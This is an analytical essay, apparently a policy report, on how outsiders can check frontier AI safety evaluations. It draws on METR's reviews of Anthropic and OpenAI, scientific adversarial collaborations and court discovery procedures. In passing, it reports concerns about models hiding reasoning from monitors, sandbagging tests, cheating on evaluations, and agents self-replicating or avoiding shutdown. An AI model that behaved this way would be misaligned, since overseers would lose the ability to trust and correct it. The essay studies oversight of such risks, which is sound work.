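The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but was less convinced that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model would act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to catch. METR and Anthropic both revised their documents during the process. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

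METR was much more critical the following spring. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

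Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up on only the worrying answers can bias the result even when every conversation is fair.

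METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible reports that the model was automating research. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two successive versions of a sabotage report on the same model.

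Readers of the public documents could not have found the one wrong answer in sixteen, though it was a small error. METR's more important objection required no private information. Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose the direction of the research.

### Two versions of the August report

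This kind of speed-up had become the main question by the time Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report. METR reviewed the relevant section in November and agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI's boost to research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor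 of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

If METR meant the doubling threshold that Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed, an estimate of 1.97 is too close to 2 to rule out a crossing by July. The evidence is less clear on the policy's other condition, that AI plausibly caused the speed-up. Brinsa reports METR's subjective estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, but says METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

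Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since the company did think the true figure was probably below two. But the statement left out the company's doubt, which concerned a threshold in its own safety policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the confident version, telling investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* found the public document moderately encouraging, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which he had no way to check.

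Only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed the difference, which is good evidence for a right to inspect materials. It also shows that inspection can be slow, since METR published its disagreement almost four months after the date it was assessing.

### OpenAI's test plan for gpt-oss

METR's review of OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss-120b, a model released in August 2025, is the closest outsiders have come to reviewing a frontier protocol. METR commented while OpenAI could still change the plan. Anyone can download this open-weight model and train it further, so OpenAI needed to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking through further training. The result was still weaker than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that fell below the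 company's High threshold, and this finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

METR (2025) and other outside reviewers read an early draft of the method, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a different model. OpenAI required their recommendations to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model at all, or the danger from better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model and shared the result.

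METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Reran all models on a corrected version, because the earlier one had overstated performance |
| Train the model on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
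| Show how biology and hacking scores change with more computing during the test | Published this for one test, by METR's account |
| State what computing, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Defined these in its paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for the High threshold, and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

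OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the company's four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the fourth, so a fault in it could have affected whether a model counted as High.

OpenAI first told METR that it uses a "holistic process" to decide whether a model is High. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. METR could therefore improve how OpenAI measured the model without learning which results would have stopped the release.

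The two organisations also disagree about how many of the 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. OpenAI says nine, while METR counts eight. The threshold criteria may explain the difference, since OpenAI lists them as clarified in its model card and METR counts them as only partly addressed. OpenAI also reports adding the computing plots for both biology and hacking, but METR found them for only one test. The review had no neutral adjudicator, who could have settled these disagreements quickly.

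OpenAI gave METR reasons for the recommendations it rejected. In the model card, it published reasons for rejecting three suggestions from its outside reviewers as a group:

- It would not rerun every test with software that makes many attempts and picks the best, because it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- It would not compare refusals in open and closed models, because its closed models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks in past tests.
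- It would not drop ProtocolQA from its danger criteria, because the test gave a safety signal that no other test provided.

The first two reasons are plausible, though an outsider would want to see the earlier results. The third is probably right too, but it deserved more scrutiny. By METR's count, removing ProtocolQA would have left o3 above the expert baseline on every remaining test, making it harder to call o3 safely below High. OpenAI did add a new laboratory troubleshooting test that used unpublished material, and o3 also fell below the expert threshold on that test. An opponent would still have asked whether OpenAI kept ProtocolQA because it was informative or because models had not yet passed it.

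### What developers promise

OpenAI chose to invite this review, and most developers' written policies give outsiders little assurance that there will be another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

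Vague wording led to one developer's 25% for outside vetting, and it is common. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The law may encourage this, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and a vague promise is hard to violate. Developers can do better than their written policies, but they can also quietly drop practices they never promised to keep.

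### Critics without an opposing interest

METR worked by invitation and under confidentiality agreements. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's work, relied mainly on public papers, but they took care to be constructive because they worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases. The pool of critics is also small. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI, for example, contributed both to that review and to the grading of the 12 policies.

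None of these reviewers stood to gain if a model failed its evaluation or shipped late. A rival developer would have had less reason to be tactful. It might have pressed OpenAI harder on its undisclosed thresholds and raised the sandbagging objection against every test. In May 2026, METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but its conclusion was still correct. A competitor would have had little reason to concede the conclusion.

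## What happens when scientific opponents design a test together?

Scientists who disagree usually run separate experiments and then find fault with each other's. In an adversarial collaboration, they design one experiment together and commit to it before anyone has seen the data. This gives a critic far more say than METR had over OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, because either side can refuse to go ahead until it considers the test fair. Opponents who have tried this have often agreed on a test but found it much harder to agree on what the result meant.

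### The procedure and its first uses

The usual procedure comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and runs roughly as follows.

1. The two sides work out exactly which claim they dispute.
2. Each side writes down what it expects to happen and which results would change its mind.
3. They design an experiment that both accept as fair and for which they predict different results.
4. They appoint a neutral arbiter to settle arguments along the way.
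5. They run the experiment, or a neutral team runs it for them. If the result is inconclusive, either side can propose a follow-up.
6. They publish together. The arbiter writes some of the paper, and each side adds its own interpretation.

Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988, in *Resolving scientific disputes by the joint design of crucial experiments by the antagonists*. Latham had found that people work about as well towards a goal that someone assigns them as towards one they helped to set. Erez had found that they do worse with assigned goals. With Locke as mediator, Latham and Erez designed new experiments and traced most of the conflict to how the experimenter assigned the goal. Latham's experimenters had explained the goal and encouraged people to accept it, while Erez's had only stated it. Both sets of results could therefore be right, though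 Latham and Erez could still disagree about which kind of instruction is more common in real workplaces.

Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, got a less clear result in 2001, in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* Kahneman's earlier work had shown that people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance. Hertwig thought many of them had misread "bank tellers and feminists" as both groups added together, and that the error would disappear if researchers used clearer wording and asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description. Asking for numbers did not always remove the error, which persisted in some versions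 of the question and disappeared in others. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about why it occurred, and they wrote separate comments.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium used the method on a much larger scale. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two leading accounts of how the brain produces experience. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), such as Giulio Tononi, hold that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and they place it mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), such as Stanislas Dehaene, hold that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and they give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

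Both men helped write the test plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The two camps and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, what would count as failure, and how they would interpret each outcome. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

In the experiment, 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. They were watching for a few particular targets, so the researchers could separate the brain activity of seeing a picture from the activity of doing the task. MRI was used to scan 120 participants, another 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded, and the other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For the MRI and magnetic recordings, the team used a third of the data to refine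 its analysis and tested the predictions on the rest.

| Question | What IIT's supporters predicted, and the result | What GNWT's supporters predicted, and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | At the back of the cortex, with no gain from adding prefrontal data. This held. | In the prefrontal cortex, for both the kind of picture and its orientation. They could detect the kind, but orientation barely or not at all. |
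| What does the brain do while the picture stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, enough to pass, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second. | Prefrontal activity flares when the picture appears and again when it disappears. Many electrodes responded at the start, but none of 655 showed the predicted pair of flares. |
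| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout. They synchronised only briefly. | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces and objects. The agreed measure did not support this, but an exploratory one did. |

The neutral researchers thought IIT's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony, and GNWT's was the lack of a burst of brain activity when the picture disappeared.

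*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that each side wrote its own interpretation of the results, and that GNWT's supporters also published a separate reading of the data. Both sides could still defend their theories because the experiment tested where in the brain each mechanism is supposed to be, not the mathematical or computational idea at the centre of the theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that a theorist could change the location and keep the idea.

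IIT's supporters could also reasonably argue that the data were thin, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for their synchrony prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The missing flare is harder for GNWT's supporters to explain, because the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, and the researchers found responses to their disappearance elsewhere in the brain. GNWT's supporters also knew about the task when they agreed to the prediction, which weakens the possible defence that people with no reason to care how long a picture lasted did not consciously notice it disappear.

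The exploratory measure of synchrony shows why it helps to agree on the analysis first. There were sensible technical reasons to try it, and it gave GNWT a better result than the agreed measure had. In an ordinary paper, a theory's supporters could have reported only the exploratory one, but because the analysis had been agreed in advance, readers could see that it came second.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. That is acceptable in a science that can wait for more data, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs a yes or a no. An adversarial collaboration on a safety evaluation would therefore also need someone with the authority to decide.

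It would also have to be faster. Cogitate's own account of the project begins with a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, seven years before the results appeared in *Nature*. The argument continues, but the opponents are still working together. Tononi and the GNWT theorist Lionel Naccache both co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a plan to test the theories in animals.

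The need for agreement can also weaken a test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from INTREPID, another collaboration on consciousness, explains that every theory needs a prediction for each experiment. Some theorists have to add assumptions to produce one, and they have little confidence in that prediction. The group may even settle on a question that is peripheral to the theories because everyone can make a prediction about it. A developer and a critic could likewise choose a test that both find acceptable because it hardly bears on the danger.

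### Believers and sceptics test extrasensory perception

In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence that people can sense the future. Participants guessed which of two curtains on a computer screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right in 53.07% of 1,560 guesses. Sceptics blamed loose methods and the tendency of journals to publish positive results. One group of sceptics repeated the experiment and found no effect, but Bem objected to the pictures they had used.

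Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to address such objections before collecting any data. They invited researchers who had taken part in the debate to help design a new replication, called the Transparent Psi Project. The panel had 15 members who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it, and Bem took part. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed that the protocol was of high quality and secure against questionable research practices. The process took about nine months, including preparation.

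The panel also approved a written conclusion for every possible outcome, so nobody could soften the wording after seeing the result. The researchers would claim support for either side only if four statistical tests all agreed. Data went straight from the experiment to a public repository that recorded every change, and three outside auditors checked the software, the data and the conduct of the sessions.

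Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, who were right in 49.89% of 37,836 guesses. If each guess is an independent coin toss, the standard error of the success rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

where n is the number of guesses. That gives about 1.27 percentage points for Bem's experiment and 0.26 for the new one. Bem's result was 2.4 standard errors above chance, which is suggestive. The new result was 0.4 below chance. If people really could guess right 53.07% of the time, the new experiment should have shown it at about 12 standard errors above chance.

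Kekecs and colleagues concluded that Bem's original result was probably an artefact, but they did not claim to have ruled out extrasensory perception. Their design was very likely to detect a true success rate of 51%, but if the true rate were 50.2% or lower, it would have wrongly supported pure chance more than half the time. So a believer can still say that the effect is tiny, or that it depends on something nobody controlled. But Bem could hardly say again that sceptics had used the wrong pictures, because the panel had approved them.

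Other researchers could also reuse the agreed protocol. In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) ran three more studies with 26,483 participants in total, and added a control in which a random number generator made the guesses. In the first study, people were right 49.48% of the time, suggesting that they did slightly worse than chance. The second study was designed to check this and seemed to confirm it, with 49.65% of 127,000 guesses correct (p = 0.013). The effect disappeared in the third study, where 50.07% of 217,800 guesses were correct.

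Walleczek and colleagues think a statistical fluke is the more plausible explanation. If they had stopped after the second study, believers would have had a new anomaly from a protocol that sceptics had approved. Agreeing on the method doesn't prevent flukes, so the parties should also agree in advance on when either can ask for a repeat.

### Forecasters argue about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question that nobody can test directly. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover.

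The participants were 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were domain experts. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

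| Group | Median probability of catastrophe before | After | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups had barely converged, and even the most worried sceptic ended with a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Some of the movement also had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited governments and the public, whose response to AI had picked up after the release of GPT-4.

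Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. At the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. A few participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, so there may have been a deeper confusion, but the groups would probably have noticed it after spending 80 hours on the argument.

Rosenberg and colleagues had also asked participants to look for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was a safety evaluation by METR or a similar group finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. For a typical pair of opponents, learning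 whether it had happened would be expected to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let U be the catastrophe and C a finding that would make someone more worried. Then

P(U) = P(C) · P(U | C) + P(not C) · P(U | not C).

The last term cannot be negative, so a sceptic who puts P(U) at 0.1% and says that C would raise it to 1% can give C at most a 10% chance. People who are nearly certain must also think they probably won't change their minds.

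The rest of the gap seems to come from broader beliefs. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. The two groups disagreed mostly about timing. They were much closer when asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, to which the median sceptic gave a probability of 30% and the median concerned participant 40%.

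These forecasts are more than three years old, and the participants might give different numbers today. METR found in early 2026 that AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them very hard to shut down. This seems to fall short of the crux, but a crux can be difficult to use because participants could disagree about whether a result like this nearly meets it or doesn't meet it at all, depending on how worried they already are. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly noted that people who expect AI to be safe may imagine a milder event than others do when they read the same question.

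### When does the method work?

Scientific opponents who work together usually change their views only slightly. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories. One said that people don't often change their minds but "just open them a little wider." Most had found the work harder than an ordinary project, with long arguments about method at the start. They reported few serious conflicts and thought that working with opponents had improved the research.

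Usually the two sides learned under which conditions each was right, as Latham and Erez had. Bowes and colleagues (2025) used 6,181 participants to test three rival hypotheses about whether political conservatives, or people at either extreme, are worse at updating their beliefs in response to evidence. The title of their paper ends with "The Answer Depends on the Question". Sometimes one side also finds a fault in its own work. One scholar told Isch and colleagues that an analytical choice by the scholar's own side had caused part of the conflict.

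These reports probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues invited 87 people, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Isch's team knew of one pair who had given up on a joint paper and published separately, and there must be others that no one has heard of.

Still, the cases suggest three conditions for success, and a dispute between a developer and its critics would meet them only in part.

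The opponents have to want an answer. Everyone in these studies volunteered, and although a theorist could lose some reputation, none of them made money by delaying the result. An academic who sincerely thinks a model is dangerous could take part on similar terms, but this would be harder for a rival developer that gains from delay. The developer under test also has a strong interest in one outcome. Kahneman's second step helps check whether a party wants an answer, because a party that can't name any result that would satisfy it probably doesn't. However, a rival could pass this check by naming a result that no model will ever achieve.

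The two sides also have to predict different results. Many disputes about capabilities would meet this condition. Suppose a critic thinks a developer has stopped a hacking test too early. The critic can predict that the model will succeed with ten times as many tokens, the developer can predict that it won't, and they can run the test to find out. They could also agree on the scoring in advance. If METR and OpenAI had agreed beforehand on how to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, at least nobody could have suspected either side of choosing between 11 hours and 270 hours after seeing the results.

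A test can't settle a dispute if both sides expect the same result. A critic who suspects a model of sandbagging expects it to do badly on the test, and so does a developer who thinks the model is weak. They need a different experiment, such as training the model further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Disagreements about the chance of catastrophe are even harder to settle this way, as the forecasters found. And critics can't say which score would change their minds about a release if the developer keeps its thresholds secret, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

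The third condition is a neutral arbiter, and frontier evaluations do not yet have one. OpenAI and METR could not agree on whether OpenAI had adopted eight or nine recommendations. A developer and a critic could appoint someone, but few candidates may have both the expertise and the independence. The Transparent Psi Project had this problem because its field is small. Two of its three auditors worked at the University of Padova, which also hosted one of the laboratories, and one of those two had published with the laboratory's leader. Kekecs and colleagues disclosed this, and the public data made it less worrying. In a frontier evaluation, much of the data would be confidential, so outsiders would have to rely more on the arbiter.

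Even a willing developer and critic would be short of time. OpenAI considered only recommendations for gpt-oss that it could carry out within 14 business days, while the psi panel needed nine months. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried using AI to help opposing scientists work together, which might speed up the process. It would be simpler to agree on a protocol for each danger threshold and reuse it for each new model. Walleczek and colleagues reused the psi protocol, though a protocol for frontier models would need regular revision as models become too capable for the tasks.

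An adversarial collaboration requires both sides to take part. Dehaene and Tononi agreed to let other people test their theories, but either could have declined. A court can order an unwilling party to hand over evidence and can appoint a neutral expert, but a critic who proposes an adversarial collaboration to an AI developer can't force it to accept.

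## How do courts let one side examine the other's tests?

In the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, each side can ask a judge to order the other to hand over evidence. METR had no such power at Anthropic. When the evidence is itself a test, or one side has to run a test to find it, American courts have sometimes given the opponent a say in how to run the test.

### Discovery and the protective order

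In US federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitles each party to material that bears on a claim or defence, as long as the request is proportionate. To decide whether it is, a judge weighs the cost of producing the material against its likely value, how much is at stake, and which side already has the information. The last factor usually helps a person who sues a large company. Parties can request documents, question witnesses under oath, and inspect or test objects. They can also require a company to choose and prepare someone to testify on its behalf. If a party refuses, a judge can fine it, tell the jury to treat a disputed fact as proved, or in extreme cases decide the whole case against it.

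Privileged material is exempt from disclosure. This covers confidential legal advice and, with some exceptions, "work product", meaning the notes and tests that lawyers and their consultants prepare for the case. Commercial secrets are not exempt, but the judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see them and how they may be used. Many orders have an "attorneys' eyes only" tier, which lets outside lawyers and approved experts read documents that their own client may not. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, the lawyers and experts read source code in a secured room, on a computer with no network connection, and can ask for paper copies of limited portions. A party must name its expert before showing them any secrets, so that the other side has time to object.

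Pip White refused to give Liam Byrne's committee the redacted parts of METR's report, mainly because other developers could learn from them. Courts use protective orders to handle this problem. If a rival sued Anthropic, the rival's lawyers and an approved expert could read the report under such an order, but its engineers could not. The protection is imperfect because an expert can't forget what she has read, so some orders also bar people who have seen the material from working on related patents for a time. Instructions for building a weapon might need a stricter arrangement, such as review by an advocate with security clearance.

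### The Broiler Chicken order

In a large case, discovery can involve millions of documents, too many for lawyers to read, so they often use technology-assisted review. Lawyers mark some documents as responsive, meaning relevant to one of the opponent's requests, or as non-responsive, and software learns from these how to rank the rest. Nobody reads the lowest-ranked documents. The party handing over the documents runs the software, decides when it has worked well enough, and saves money by stopping early, while its opponents never see the responsive documents that the software missed. A frontier developer that tests its own model is in a similar position.

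Buyers of chicken faced this problem after they accused large American poultry producers of conspiring to raise prices. The answer came in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). Maura Grossman, an expert on this kind of software, served as special master, a person whom a judge appoints to manage part of a case. Either side could use the software, on these terms:

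1. The side using it disclosed the product and vendor, how it would train the algorithm, which kinds of document it would include or leave out, and how it would check quality.
2. The other side had seven days to raise concerns. It could also propose example documents for the training.
3. The side using the software could refuse. If the two could not agree, the special master decided, and either could ask the court to review her decision.
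4. Once the searching side believed it had found substantially everything, it drew a random sample of 3,000 documents. It took 500 from those marked responsive, 500 from those that people had read and rejected, and 2,000 from those that the algorithm had excluded and nobody had read.
5. A lawyer who knew the case coded all 3,000 again, without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it before.
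6. The opponents received a table of the results, an estimate of recall, and any responsive document in the sample that they did not already have, unless it was privileged. If they disputed that the search was substantially complete, the special master ruled.

The opponents thus had notice, comment, a chance to propose training examples, and objection with a ruling. They had no veto.

Recall is the share of all the responsive documents that the search found. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the sizes of the three groups (marked responsive, rejected by people, excluded by the algorithm), and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the numbers of responsive documents in the three samples. Then

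found = N₁ × r₁ / 500

wrongly rejected by people = N₂ × r₂ / 500

wrongly excluded by the algorithm = N₃ × r₃ / 2,000

recall = found / (found + wrongly rejected + wrongly excluded).

Here is an invented example.

| Group | Size | Responsive documents in the sample | Estimated responsive documents in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Rejected by people | 200,000 | 10 of 500 | 4,000 |
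| Excluded by the algorithm | 1,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 20,000 |

Recall is 90,000 / (90,000 + 4,000 + 20,000), or about 79%. The court described 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but did not treat the number as decisive. The 24,000 missing documents might be duplicates and newsletters, or they might include an email that proves the conspiracy, so the parties also had to look at what was found in the sample.

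The estimate is also less exact than it looks. In the last sample, 2% of the documents were responsive, and the standard error of that figure is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) ≈ 0.31 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%, or from 13,900 to 26,100 documents. This uncertainty alone puts recall anywhere from about 75% to 83%, and errors in the other two samples widen the range a little. If a party claims 79% recall, its actual recall could be above the court's range or near the middle of it.

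In a lawsuit by peanut farmers, the *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia set the required precision in advance. The sample of rejected documents had to be large enough to keep the margin of error on recall within three percentage points, up to a limit of 2,500 documents. That limit could prevent a sample from reaching the required margin, since a three-point margin in the chicken example would take about 4,000 documents from the excluded group alone. Even so, it seems better to argue about precision before a test than after it. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had an interval of 5 to 40 hours, and an opponent who had been promised a particular margin could have asked for more tasks.

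The weakest point in the Illinois procedure is the lawyer who codes the sample. The side that ran the search picks the lawyer, who may have worked on the original review. Blind coding stops the lawyer from defending earlier decisions one document at a time, but it can't correct a narrow idea of relevance. Suppose a strict lawyer rejects 20 borderline documents in the first sample, 5 in the second and 20 in the third. Recall becomes 86,000 / (86,000 + 2,000 + 10,000), or about 88%. The search looks better even though the lawyer recognised fewer responsive documents, because borderline cases made up more of what the algorithm had missed. The opponents would struggle to notice, since they don't receive the sampled documents that the lawyer called irrelevant.

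The calculation also leaves out anything that keyword searches removed before the algorithm ran. The court assumed in this calculation that the collection was already adequate, and gave the parties a separate procedure for disputing the keywords. If the keywords had kept only 80% of the responsive documents, the recall of the whole process would be about 63%. A frontier evaluation can fail in a similar way if testers score every task correctly but choose tasks that don't test for the danger.

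### Who chooses the method?

The parties in the chicken case negotiated their procedure early. Without an agreement, the side that has the documents usually chooses how to search them. In January 2020, plaintiffs suing Mercedes-Benz over emissions asked a special master, Dennis Cavanaugh, to make the company use technology-assisted review. According to the law firm Sidley, he accepted that the software was widely recognised as cheaper and better than keyword searching, but let the company choose because a responding party is best placed to decide how to search its own records. He warned that he would have little sympathy if the company later complained about the cost.

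This rule makes sense because a company knows its own files and pays for the search, and an opponent who could dictate the method could make the search ruinously expensive. But the rule also lets the company design the test, even though it has the most to lose from a thorough one.

The drug manufacturer Teva relied on it later that year and lost. Patients alleged that the blood-pressure drug valsartan contained cancer-causing chemicals. Both sides had agreed, in a June 2019 court order, to cooperate on any search software before using it to narrow the documents. They then spent about a year negotiating search terms. On 1 July 2020, Teva told the plaintiffs that it was using software and might leave some documents unread. By August they had nearly agreed on a protocol, but Teva refused to let the agreement become a court order or to let the plaintiffs inspect 5,000 documents that the software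 had rejected.

Teva then ran its own check of the software without telling the plaintiffs. Its reviewers read 15,000 rejected documents and judged 109 of them responsive, or 0.73%. Teva added that almost all of these were duplicates or only marginally relevant. This percentage doesn't measure recall. In the chicken example, only 2% of the excluded documents are responsive, but they make up more than a sixth of all the responsive ones. At a rate of 0.73%, Teva's 260,375 unread documents from the employees whose files mattered most would include about 1,900 responsive ones.

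In the *In re Valsartan* decision (2020), Magistrate Judge Joel Schneider of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey agreed that a producing party may initially choose its own method, but held that a negotiated protocol overrides that choice once it is a court order. He objected that Teva had designed both the process and the check alone and then presented them as finished. He did not decide whether Teva's software worked, and he found no bad faith. He wrote that the plaintiffs would have needed "discovery about discovery" to judge Teva's figures fairly. He ordered Teva to use the August protocol, which let the plaintiffs choose 5,000 rejected documents to inspect. That inspection addresses the main weakness of the Illinois procedure because opponents can see for themselves what the other side calls irrelevant.

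The plaintiffs won because of a promise that Teva had made in 2019. Schneider expressly left open what would happen without a court order of this kind. Teva's expert was Maura Grossman, who had been the special master in the chicken case. This was not improper, but it suggests that qualified neutral people are as scarce here as they were for the psi experiments.

Plaintiffs who sued 3M over allegedly defective military earplugs helped train the classifier used to find relevant documents. The two sides had tested an earlier version and could not agree on how many relevant documents it had missed. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020), both sides labelled 1,500 new training documents. 3M had five business days to remove privileged ones, and the plaintiffs had five more to read the rest. The sides then exchanged their labels and had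 three days to settle their differences, after which the judge would decide any that remained.

They also agreed in advance on when 3M could stop reviewing documents. It had to read at least 5,000 of the highest-ranked unread documents and then continue in batches of 1,000. It could stop once it had handed over 32,500 more documents, or once a batch contained fewer than 45 responsive ones. In the second case, both sides would read the next 1,000 together. If they found at least 65 relevant documents, 3M had to read at least 3,000 more before it could stop because a batch fell below 45, unless it reached the 32,500 limit first.

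These numbers are arbitrary, but everyone knew them before seeing the results. OpenAI would not tell METR its equivalent numbers for gpt-oss. The procedure for labels could also work for AI evaluations, because it divides a large argument about method into small questions that a judge can answer one at a time. METR and OpenAI could have used it to settle whether particular runs of GPT-5.6 Sol counted as cheating.

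Courts also turn down opponents who ask for too much. In 2023, Walgreens, a pharmacy chain in a dispute over drug prices, doubted that the plaintiffs had searched their files properly. Its proposed check would have required them to review 86,072 documents just to learn whether there was a problem, according to the legal news site eDiscovery Today. Grossman, again the special master, called the check unduly burdensome. She instead ordered the plaintiffs to review a blind sample of 6,000 documents and declare under penalty of perjury that they had done the review properly. An excessive check is easier to spot than one a party negotiated because it knew it would pass.

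### Tests that use up the evidence

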